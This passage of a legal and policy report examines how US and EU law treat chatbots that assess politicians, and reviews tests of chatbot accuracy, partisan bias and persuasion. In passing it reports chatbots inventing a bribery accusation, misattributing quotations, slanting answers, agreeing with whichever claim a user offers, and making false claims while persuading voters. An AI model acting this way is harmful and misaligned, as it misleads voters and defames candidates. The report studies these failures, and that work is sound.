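An inactive commission doesn't fully protect a provider. If the FEC fails to act on a complaint within 120 days, the person who filed it can sue the commission. If a judge rules the delay unlawful and the FEC still does nothing for 30 days, that person can sue the provider. Vale could use this procedure to prolong a weak complaint and increase the provider's legal bills, but she probably wouldn't get a result before the election. Even when the FEC had a quorum, it took more than eight months to reject the Gmail complaint and almost ten to reject the first one about the Post articles.

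### Charities that publish scorecards

A charity that uses AI to score politicians risks more than an AI company does. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code lets donors deduct gifts to a charity but bars the charity from taking part in any campaign for or against a candidate, and *Citizens United* did not lift that ban.

The rule is broad enough to cover a bar association's ratings of judicial candidates. The New York City bar association published ratings such as "approved" and "not approved", and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) refused it charitable status because of them. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Association of the Bar of the City of New York v. Commissioner* (1988). The court held that it didn't matter that nobody had shown the ratings were partisan, or that they were a small part of the association's work. The association had published its opinion of the candidates'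 fitness so that voters would take it into account, and the law has no exception for a small amount of campaigning.

This makes it risky for a charity to publish the earlier example scorecard, which gave Vale 67.7 out of 100. The charity could not defend the score by showing that a chatbot had applied the same formula to everyone, because judging candidates by professional standards instead of party did not protect the bar association. Releasing the scores in October under the heading "Who deserves re-election?" would be especially risky.

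Charities can publish voting records more safely. In a 1980 ruling, the IRS let a charity print in its newsletter how every member of Congress had voted on selected issues and mark whether each vote matched the charity's own position. The IRS counted this wide coverage in the charity's favor. The charity also did not identify who was running for re-election or time the publication to an election, and it sent the newsletter to its usual few thousand readers around the country. A charity could use AI to compile a similar list of all 100 senators' votes after each session. The charity would be wise to leave out an overall grade and to keep off the page any chatbot that visitors could ask whom to vote for. A 501(c)(4) advocacy group has more freedom because it may do some campaigning, as long as that is not its main activity, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts.

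### State laws on deceptive election media

The bribery sentence probably falls outside most state laws on deceptive AI in elections, which concern fake images, audio and video. Michigan, for example, requires a notice on paid political ads that contain such material. In June 2026 a complaint there accused a political action committee of airing an AI-made ad about the congressional candidate Bridget Brink without the notice, according to News From The States' *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026).

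California went further in 2024 with two laws. AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive election content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment and AB 2655 for conflicting with Section 230.

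AB 2655 mentioned "the output of chatbots", but covered only audio or visual media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. The false claim "Prosecutors investigated her for bribery" doesn't fit that definition because it isn't a fake record. A convincing picture of an indictment with Vale's name on it would come closer. A few states also punish false statements about candidates in any medium, including plain text.

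The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC in 2023 to treat malicious deepfakes of candidates as a form of fraud that federal law already bans, but the commission declined to write a rule, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*. The proposed rule would have covered only fake images and audio, so it would not have applied to a false statement in a chatbot's answer.

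## What European Union election rules require of chatbots

Four European Union laws affect what a chatbot can tell voters about politicians. Unlike Brazil's rule, none of them bans chatbots from ranking candidates, but draft guidelines under one give companies a reason to stop such rankings.

| Law | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political advertising regulation | Sponsors of political ads, and companies that prepare or publish them | Fully applicable since October 10, 2025 | National authorities |
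| Digital Services Act, election duties | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Applicable, but ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply | European Commission |
| AI Act, voting category | Mainly providers of AI systems intended to influence votes | Applies from December 2, 2027 | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Nearly every organization that handles personal data | Applicable since May 2018 | National data protection authorities |

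Suppose Senator Vale holds office in an EU country, and a voter there receives the same four sentences about her.

### Who paid for the answer

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) requires political ads to carry a label and a notice identifying the sponsor. In the three months before an election, most sponsors from outside the EU may not buy ads about it. The rules apply to ads shown in the EU wherever the sponsor or publisher is based, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025). They do not regulate whether an ad is true, so defamation law still governs the bribery accusation.

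A message can be a political ad only if someone normally pays for it, an organization produces it with its own staff, or it belongs to a campaign run under contract. Such a message counts if it is "by, for or on behalf of a political actor", unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else must also be "liable and designed to influence" an election, voting behavior or the making of a law.

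The regulation exempts views and other content for which a media organization has editorial responsibility, unless a third party specifically paid for them. It also exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity. As with the American press exemption, a newspaper's own chatbot has a better claim to the media exemption than a general-purpose chatbot does. But a provider doesn't need an exemption if its chatbot's answers never meet the definition of an ad.

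An independent chatbot's advice to "vote for her opponent" probably does not meet the second test. The European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), a consultation draft that preceded the final guidelines, lists what authorities should consider under that test, including a message's sponsor, wording, timing, audience and objective. The advice is worded like an ad, and in October it would also be timed like one. But it has no sponsor, and the chatbot gave it only because a voter asked. The draft also warns against deciding that a message was designed to influence voters purely because it had that effect, so an experiment showing that chatbots change people's votes would not be enough to prove that the advice was designed to do so.

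The answer changes if the provider deliberately set its chatbot against Vale. That could count as in-house political advertising, which an organization produces for itself. Under the draft's reading, in-house ads need no label or sponsor notice when nobody provides a publishing service, and only the limits on targeting apply. A company that secretly took sides on its own behalf might therefore have fewer duties than one that a party openly hired.

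If the opponent's party pays the provider to have its chatbot criticize Vale, the answers are ads under the first test, even if they never mention the election. A discount or a free trip can count as payment. "Senator Vale missed 41 of 200 votes" would then need a label, although the same true sentence needs none when nobody has paid for it. The provider would also have to identify the party, keep records and give users a way to report answers that break the rules.

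A party that builds a chatbot with its own staff and runs it on its own website is acting in-house. If the party hires an agency, it is less clear whether the work counts as in-house. The European Commission treats a party's own social media post as in-house even if a paid firm helped prepare it, but treats a series of posts prepared under contract as an advertising campaign.

The EU's limits on targeting require a person's explicit consent to the use of their data for political advertising, and ban profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions. A campaign chatbot that worked out a voter's politics from the conversation and adjusted its pitch would probably break that ban.

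A nonprofit's voting advice application is probably not a political ad if it takes no party money and applies the same formula to every party, since its purpose is to tell voters where the parties stand. Advertising the app is riskier, because the Commission's draft counts even a campaign to raise turnout as an attempt to influence voting behavior. If the nonprofit hired an agency to promote the app as a way to get young people to vote, the promotion could be a political ad even though the app was not. Ties to a party could make the app itself a political ad, because the regulation counts organizations indirectly related to a party's activities as political actors.

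### Election risks at very large services

The Digital Services Act's exemption for hosts concerns liability for other people's content. Articles 34 and 35 separately require very large platforms and search engines to assess how their services could harm elections, among other things. They must do this at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Independent auditors check their compliance.

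These duties concern the service as a whole, so they would not get the chatbot's statement about Vale and bribery corrected. If a chatbot regularly confused candidates with people under investigation, its provider would have to find and reduce that problem, but one mistake about one senator is unlikely to create that obligation.

Companies must also consider freedom of expression. Article 34 lists harm to fundamental rights as a separate risk, and Article 35 requires companies to consider how their countermeasures affect those rights. A provider that responded to election risk by having its chatbot withhold all criticism of incumbents could create a risk to freedom of expression.

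The law does not specify which measures a chatbot needs, but the Commission recommended some in guidelines it adopted in March 2024, before that year's European Parliament elections. It advised services that use generative AI to draw on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, when answering questions about elections, to show users which sources they used and to warn that the answers may be wrong. It also recommended testing systems before release, measuring their accuracy on election questions and marking realistic AI-made images, audio and video.

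The guidelines are recommendations, so a company may choose other measures, but it should be ready to show the Commission that those measures are equally effective. This gives the advice more weight than its legal status suggests. The section on generative AI mostly concerns deception and factual errors. It does not recommend that companies refuse to compare candidates or keep unflattering facts from voters.

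In March 2024 the European Commission asked Microsoft about the election risks of the AI features in its search engine Bing, including false answers that could mislead voters. It found the reply incomplete, and on May 17 it ordered the company to supply internal documents and data within ten days or face fines. The Commission did not order Microsoft to change any answer, and it does not appear to have opened formal proceedings.

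The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services on August 31, 2026, designating it as a search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months to comply, so its duties to assess and reduce election risks begin in January 2027. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* reports that breaches can cost a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

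The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that it is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. ChatGPT can also answer without searching. They argue that the chat function may still fall within the risk assessment as a "related system", and that the assessment should in any case consider how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources.

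If the narrower reading prevails, the assessment would cover a bribery accusation that ChatGPT wrote after searching the web but might not cover the same accusation written from its training alone, even though a voter would see no difference. The narrower reading may leave out few answers to election questions if ChatGPT searches as often as Anthropic's models did in Anthropic's tests.

Designation also gives outsiders ways to examine ChatGPT. As Vermeulen and Lemoine explain, approved researchers can request OpenAI's data to study risks, including risks to elections, and other researchers gain a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. OpenAI must also publish a repository of the ads it shows. It announced shortly before the designation that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. None of these measures gives a candidate access to private conversations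 in which ChatGPT has told voters about her.

Google Search, Bing and X have been on the list since 2023, so the duties already cover AI features built into them. The duties don't apply to smaller standalone chatbots, even those that recommend candidates.

### AI systems "intended" to influence votes

The AI Act applies stricter rules to systems that it classifies as high-risk. Point 8(b) of its Annex III includes AI systems in that category if their provider intends them to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output voters do not see directly, such as software that schedules a campaign's rallies.

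The EU allows high-risk systems, but the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. For a system meant to influence voting, the provider must also check its own compliance before release and register the system in an EU database. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

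These duties are not yet in effect. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the law firm Arthur Cox reports that an agreement in principle in May 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from most of the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Few providers will probably rely on this exemption for long, because they often replace their chatbots' models.

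Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends almost entirely on whether it is "intended" to influence voting. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say a system must be aimed at electoral influence, "not merely be incidentally capable of it". A chatbot built to answer homework questions would therefore not qualify, even if it happened to change votes. Whether a system succeeds is irrelevant, so a chatbot that a party built to win votes would qualify even if it persuaded nobody.

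A provider's description and advertising of its system both count as evidence of the system's purpose. A company that promoted its chatbot with the slogan "Not sure about Senator Vale? Ask us" would have difficulty denying that it meant to influence voters. According to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough if the company's positioning of the product in effect promotes that use.

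The draft's examples cover several of the tools that voters use:

| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| A party's chatbot that argues for its candidate | Yes |
| An AI voting advice application that presents the "closest match" | Yes |
| A static questionnaire with fixed scoring | No, because it is not an AI system |
| A general chatbot that declines to give voting advice | No |
| A tool that tracks what elected officials propose in parliament | No |

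An independent nonprofit's AI voting advice application probably isn't an ad under the political advertising regulation, but it would be high-risk under the AI Act because its recommendations can steer voters toward a party. The Act may also cover newspapers that offer such applications. A small organization could avoid the cost of compliance by using a fixed formula, though voters might then be unable to ask follow-up questions.

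General chatbots are the hardest case. The European Commission places them outside the category if they have "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections. It gives two examples: a chatbot that clearly tells users it cannot give voting advice, and one that provides only neutral, factual information about elections.

EPD, a European organization that works on democracy, infers in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) that a general chatbot without such safeguards can be high-risk, just like a dedicated voting advice tool. EPD welcomes this but wants the final guidelines to state the rule explicitly and explain which safeguards are enough.

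That inference goes further than the draft's wording. Under the draft, a chatbot with safeguards is outside the category, but it does not follow that every chatbot without them is inside it. A provider that is indifferent to elections could install no filter without intending to influence a vote. Treating its inaction as intention would be hard to reconcile with the draft's distinction between a system's aim and its incidental effects. EPD's reading is more persuasive for a provider that knows voters use its chatbot for recommendations and encourages this use.

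A provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk category can have its chatbot refuse to recommend a vote, and might also have it refuse questions about Vale's performance. A cautious lawyer would probably advise removing a statement like "She is among the least effective senators" because it is not neutral information.

Reporting the missed votes should be safe, since the second example includes "objective information on parties and candidates". But the draft illustrates this with references to candidates' official websites, and Vale's website probably doesn't include her attendance record. If companies limit themselves to such references, much of the information voters get will be what candidates chose to publish about themselves. The example of the parliamentary tracking tool supports a broader reading, because it describes a system that reports what officials have done without being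 intended to influence an election.

The Commission could remove much of this doubt by adding sourced criticism of an official's record to its examples of neutral information. EPD expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted them by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind courts. A provider that disagrees with its classification can argue that the guidelines interpret the word "intended" too broadly, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the act.

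### A politician's rights over her data

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information about an identifiable living person, and politicians have the same basic rights as everyone else. Vale can ask a provider to correct inaccurate data about her under Article 16 and, in some circumstances, to erase data under Article 17. She does not have to prove actual malice, or even that the false sentence harmed her.

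The bribery accusation is inaccurate, so she would have a strong case for getting it corrected. A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would probably not satisfy the law. In May 2024 a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that such warnings help users but don't meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement on their own.

The verdict that Vale is ineffective is also personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam paper, the Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person. The court added that the right to correction does not let a candidate rewrite wrong answers after the exam. By similar reasoning, Vale could correct the attendance figures behind a verdict but could hardly demand a better one.

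In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the country's data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The filter on Brian Hood's name has the same drawback, since it also blocks other information about him.

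In March 2025 noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had no public role. ChatGPT had falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, and had included real details such as his home town. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published final decision, so it remains unclear what a regulator would order a provider to do.

Vale has a weaker case for erasure. Article 17 makes an exception for data needed for freedom of expression and information, and the public has an interest in knowing whether a senator attends votes. In *Google Spain* (2014), which created the "right to be forgotten" in search results, the Court of Justice also recognized that a person's role in public life can justify keeping information available.

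The court set out a sensible way to handle disputed facts in a later case, *TU and RE v Google* (2022). It held that a search engine must remove a link if the person requesting removal shows that a significant part of the page is manifestly inaccurate. That person must supply the evidence that can reasonably be expected, but does not need a court judgment. The search engine does not have to investigate the facts itself. Applying this rule to chatbots would be much like judging a defamation complaint by the evidence submitted with it.

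Article 85 of the GDPR requires each EU country to reconcile data protection with free expression, and to make exemptions for journalistic, academic, artistic and literary work where necessary. The exemptions differ, so a provider may have one in one country but not in another.

It is doubtful whether a general chatbot's processing of personal data counts as journalism. The Court of Justice defines journalism broadly enough to include people outside the traditional media. In *Buivids* (2019), it held that a man who filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube might qualify. But in *Google Spain*, it said that a search engine's processing did not appear to be journalistic. A chatbot's provider could still rely on the protection for free expression in Article 17 of the GDPR, and on the broader duty in Article 85 to reconcile free expression with data protection.

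### Where an incumbent government could press

An incumbent who wants less criticism could try several regulators. Her government could ask the national advertising authority to treat a chatbot's answers as unlabelled political ads, or she could complain to the data protection authority as a private citizen. She could also complain to the digital services coordinator, the national regulator for the Digital Services Act. Only the Commission enforces the election duties of very large services, so the most that national authorities can do about those duties is ask the Commission to examine a service. A government can also write to the Commission directly, as Poland's did about Grok.

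EU law requires most of these national bodies to act independently. The Court of Justice enforced that requirement in 2014, when it ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. But formally independent bodies are sometimes less independent in practice. Hungary later chose its media authority as digital services coordinator, although a parliament controlled by Viktor Orbán's party had elected the authority's leading members.

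Authorities have already used data protection law to pressure journalists. In November 2018 the investigative outlet RISE Project published material linking Liviu Dragnea, the leader of Romania's governing party, to a company under investigation for fraud. Romania's data protection authority demanded to know where the journalists got the personal data and warned of fines of up to €20 million. The European Commission publicly reminded Romania of the exemption for journalism. A chatbot provider that got a similar letter would be less sure that the exemption covered it, and would have no reporters of its own wanting to defend the story.

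National governments nominate the Commission's members, so it is not a neutral regulator by design. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act, warned Elon Musk in a public letter about X's duties under the act, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on the platform. The Commission said Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president or the other commissioners. The letter did not order X to do anything, so X had no decision to challenge in court.

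Regulators with no political stake can also put pressure on chatbot providers. Before the Dutch election in October 2025, the country's data protection authority urged voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on providers to stop their systems from giving it. The authority had test results to support its warning. But its request to providers was not binding either, and the AI Act's voting category was not yet in effect.

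When a regulator issues a binding decision, the provider can challenge it in court, and judges must apply the right to receive and impart information in Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A regulator that ordered a chatbot to stop mentioning Vale's 41 missed votes would have to explain which law the true statement broke. Vale's government would find it easier to ask the company informally, because neither the government nor the company would have to give reasons.

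## How accurate and even-handed AI assessments are

The Dutch data protection authority supported its October 2025 request to chatbot providers with its own test. Much of the argument over AI assessments depends on such evidence. If chatbots often make errors about politicians or favor one side, it is easier to justify a ban like Brazil's and to argue that a provider was negligent. If they are mostly reliable, a ban deprives voters of useful information, and free-speech lawyers have a stronger case for protecting the answers.

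### The Dutch test

*AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) compared four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established Dutch voting advice applications. The Dutch data protection authority invented voters whose views came from the parties' own positions, then asked the chatbots which party suited each voter. The far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Some other parties almost never came first, even for voters who agreed with them on everything.

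Because the voters' views came from party positions, the testers knew which party each voter should get. If a test had 100 such voters for each of ten parties, any two parties should come first for about 200 of the 1,000 voters, or 20%. The expected share in the Dutch test depends on how many voters the authority created for each party, but a chatbot makes a mistake whenever it passes over a party its user fully agrees with. PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had won the most seats at the previous election, so the models may have been trained on more text about them.

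Real voters' views fit a single party less neatly than those of invented voters, because real voters agree with one party on housing and another on immigration. Kieskompas and StemWijzer also use different questions and can match the same person with different parties, so neither gives a definitive answer for such voters. Atkinson and Saproza found nearly 70% agreement with a published formula for real German voters. That is better than the Dutch result, but about three in ten voters were still matched with a different party.

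The Dutch test is very weak evidence of how well a chatbot answers questions about a politician's record. Matching a voter to a party means comparing two lists of positions. A question like "How has Senator Vale performed?" requires the chatbot to decide which facts matter, find them and judge them. Its result on the Dutch test therefore doesn't show whether it would describe Vale's attendance fairly or invent a bribery investigation.

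The authority blamed the failures on how chatbots work and argued that AI systems giving voting advice should have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, Security Management reported. A chatbot could put the voter's answers through a published formula and explain the result, instead of working out the match itself. Yamil Velez, the Columbia political scientist, similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer that election tools should ideally rely on a verified database of candidates' policies instead of the whole internet.

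### Wrong dates and wrong candidates

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI services commissioned by Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, during the 2026 midterm campaign. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers to these voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

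Across all the questions, Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Questions about voting asked in Spanish drew a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were in Spanish. Gardner, who founded the nonprofit, argued that AI systems that can't get simple facts right should not provide them.

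These figures are alarming for voters but are weak evidence about whether chatbots are fair to politicians. A voter who turns up on the wrong day loses her vote whichever candidate she prefers, and the mistake defames nobody. Election officials also publish the right answer, so a provider can reduce the harm by sending people to it. In a States United Democracy Center study of nearly 1,000 chatbot answers, fewer than half did this. An accusation against Vale is harder to check because there may be no official page that settles it.

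Across all the questions in the nonprofit's test, which also covered candidates' backgrounds, policies and controversies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Another 5.8% were misleading without being clearly false. ITS Rio found a similar error rate, 4%, in its Brazilian tests.

The Washington Post tested six chatbots on who was on the ballot by asking them for guides to the races at an address in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Of the more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not say which congressional district the address was in. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one, or about 11% of all the guides. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes, but only because they usually named no district, so a low error rate can reflect abstention rather than accuracy.

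These mistakes can make even a balanced assessment useless. Claude told a voter in Wyoming that the US Senate race was between Curt Meier and Ana Cordova, who were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction. Schaul and Duncan traced some errors to voter-guide websites that appeared to be AI-generated. ChatGPT had relied on one in Georgia whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop".

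Amazon said it had found the cause of its errors and stopped Alexa from making voter guides. OpenAI said it fixes problems once it learns of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonpartisan source of voting information. Google said AI Mode checks its claims against trusted data. Microsoft said it was looking into the results.

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems, reported much worse results in May 2026 after putting more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% could include accurate and neutral answers that failed because they cited a foreign state broadcaster.

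The 36% is a more useful figure, but counting answers with any error makes long answers look bad. If each factual claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a 2% error rate per claim, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 33% chance. Forum AI may therefore have found many answers that contain a wrong date or percentage, which would not mean that a third of what chatbots write about elections is false. The two tests also used different questions and services, and the nonprofit did not test Grok, which did worst on Forum AI's election questions. In both tests, ChatGPT made far fewer errors than Claude.

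One of the errors reported in Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* is the kind that worries Vale. Claude attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. The source had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. This mistake did little harm, but a chatbot that confuses two politicians can also report that the wrong one is under criminal investigation.

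None of these tests shows whether voters would have done better without AI. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. He added that most voters won't spend hours researching their options at a county office. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes another test, in which chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who studies how people check information online, said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

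### How testers measure political bias

One unfavorable answer, such as the low ranking of Donald Trump that prompted Missouri's letters, is little evidence of whether an AI system is even-handed. Researchers therefore often use paired prompts, which make the same request twice and change only the political side.

Suppose a tester invents Senator Marsh, a colleague of Vale's from the other party, and gives the two senators identical records. The tester then asks a chatbot to write a case for re-electing each senator. A grader, either a person or another AI model, scores the two answers.

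| | Case for Vale | Case for Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse? | No | No |
| Length | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
| Tone, from −2 (hostile) to +2 (warm) | 0 | +2 |
| Counterarguments it added | Three | None |

The chatbot argued warmly and at length for Marsh but undercut its own case for Vale, a difference that a tester who counted only refusals would miss. Because the two records are the same, only the name, the party or chance can explain the difference.

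Chatbots vary their answers, so an uneven result can arise by chance. If the tester runs 100 independent pairs and the chatbot has no slant, each party should get the better answer about 50 times, with a standard deviation of five. Chance could easily produce a split of 54 to 46, but it would almost never produce a split of 80 to 20, which is six standard deviations from even.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The test scores whether the model engages equally with both prompts in a pair, how often it acknowledges opposing views, and how often it refuses. Most of the topics are policies, such as the parties' positions on healthcare, so the scores are weaker evidence of how the model treats an individual politician's record.

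Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic checked its grades against GPT-5's, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two models can share a blind spot, so their agreement does not prove that either is right. When they disagreed, it was sometimes because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

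OpenAI looks for five kinds of bias in answers to about 500 prompts. The model may dismiss the user's view, amplify it, present political opinions as its own, cover only one side, or refuse without good reason. A grading model gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Earlier models scored up to 0.138, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most. The test leaves out web search, which is a serious gap for elections because chatbots answer many questions about candidates by searching.

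### Why the companies and outsiders disagree

The companies' scores suggest that most leading chatbots treat the two sides similarly. Forum AI found a consistent slant in the same products, but it tested later versions of at least some of them.

| Chatbot | Even-handedness, Anthropic, November 2025 | Direction of partisan failures on election questions, Forum AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97% | 90% leaned left |
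| Grok | 96% | 76% leaned right |
| Claude | 94–95% | All leaned left |
| ChatGPT | 89% | 92% leaned left |

In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95% and 96% for two newer models. These results are partly consistent with Forum AI's. A score of 95% does not show which side benefited in the remaining cases, so a chatbot could treat 95 pairs out of 100 equally and favor the left in the other five. But Forum AI also found failures of neutrality in almost a quarter of all answers, too many to explain this way.

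The two also define neutrality differently. Forum AI asked chatbots to respond to two statements, one saying that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it was given. Forum AI failed both answers, but a test of equal engagement might pass them because ChatGPT treated both sides alike. Grok took the conservative position both times, which any paired test should detect. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either.

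Forum AI's grades come from its own AI judges, which agreed with its bipartisan panel of experts 86% of the time, leaving room for error when failures are rare. When the audit appeared, Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, and the other three companies did not comment. Campbell Brown, who co-founded Forum AI, complained that model companies are "grading their own homework". That is a fair criticism, but Forum AI sells evaluations, so it has its own incentive to find problems.

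Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral to users. Perceptions are good evidence of whether voters trust an answer, but readers may also see bias in a true statement they dislike.

Some tests cannot detect partisan bias. The midterm study for Innovating for the Public Good included questions that repeated common attacks on candidates. For those questions, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4% of the sources cited, and local news rose to 31%. The researchers asked only about attacks on Democrats, so the results do not show whether Republicans would have received the same treatment. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that the MIT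 team that tracked chatbots during the 2024 campaign considered it too early for definitive conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

### How far chatbots move voters

A slant matters more if it changes votes. In the American part of the *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues, about 2,300 people talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. Similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles shifted opposition voters by around ten points.

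A voter who moves from 20 to 24 on such a scale still prefers the same candidate, so the American effect would change few votes except among undecided voters. The larger shifts in Canada and Poland could matter more in a close race. Participants in all of these experiments had agreed to a political conversation for a study, so the effects may be smaller among voters at home, who can leave the conversation at any time.

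*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports larger experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues, though not about candidates. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less.

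The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of them. A model prompted to keep producing evidence may run out of accurate claims and start inventing false ones, so the finding does not prove that falsehoods persuade better than facts.

Lin and colleagues likewise found that the chatbots persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of it inaccurate. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. A paired test that measured only length and tone could miss that difference.

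Both studies are also relevant to how much a ban could achieve. If chatbots persuade mainly through factual claims, a rule against saying "vote for her opponent" would remove only a small part of their influence. A provider could obey the rule and still move voters by choosing which facts its chatbot presents.

### Telling bias from accurate criticism

Equal treatment is a good standard for policy debates, where a chatbot can make the best case for each side, but it works badly for judging people, because their records differ.

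By swapping the names on two records, a tester can measure how much of a gap in scores comes from the record and how much from the name. Suppose Vale missed 41 votes, Marsh missed three, and a chatbot scores each record out of ten for attendance under each name:

| | Record with 41 missed votes | Record with 3 missed votes |
|---|---|---|
| Under Vale's name | 4 | 8 |
| Under Marsh's name | 6 | 9 |

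With their real records, Vale gets 4 and Marsh gets 9, a gap of five points. The better record raises the score by an average of 3.5 points across both names (from 5 to 8.5), and Marsh's name raises it by an average of 1.5 points across both records (from 6 to 7.5). The 3.5 points are an accurate unfavorable finding about Vale and the other 1.5 are bias, so an unbiased chatbot would still rank Vale lower.

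The method works less well for famous politicians because their names lead the model to draw on what it has learned about them, some of which may be relevant. If its training data mentioned that Vale was in hospital, the model might reasonably excuse her absences but not Marsh's. The tester can reduce this problem by telling the model to use only the record supplied, or by inventing politicians and changing only the party.

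This test also covers only the facts that the tester supplies. In practice the chatbot chooses the facts, and it can be unfair by leaving some out. To check for this, a tester can list important facts about each politician before seeing any answers, ideally with help from both parties, and count how many the chatbot includes. If it regularly mentions Marsh's illness but not Vale's, the count will show it. People may disagree about what belongs on the list, but they can see what the tester chose.

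In an example from Forum AI, ChatGPT was asked about political corruption. It first declined to call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then offered a shortlist and named Trump as "the clearest top case". Forum AI treated this as a failure of neutrality. It is fair to criticize ChatGPT for contradicting itself, but naming a politician from one party isn't enough to show bias. A tester would also need to know which conduct ChatGPT counted as corrupt and whether it would name a Democrat who had done the same things.

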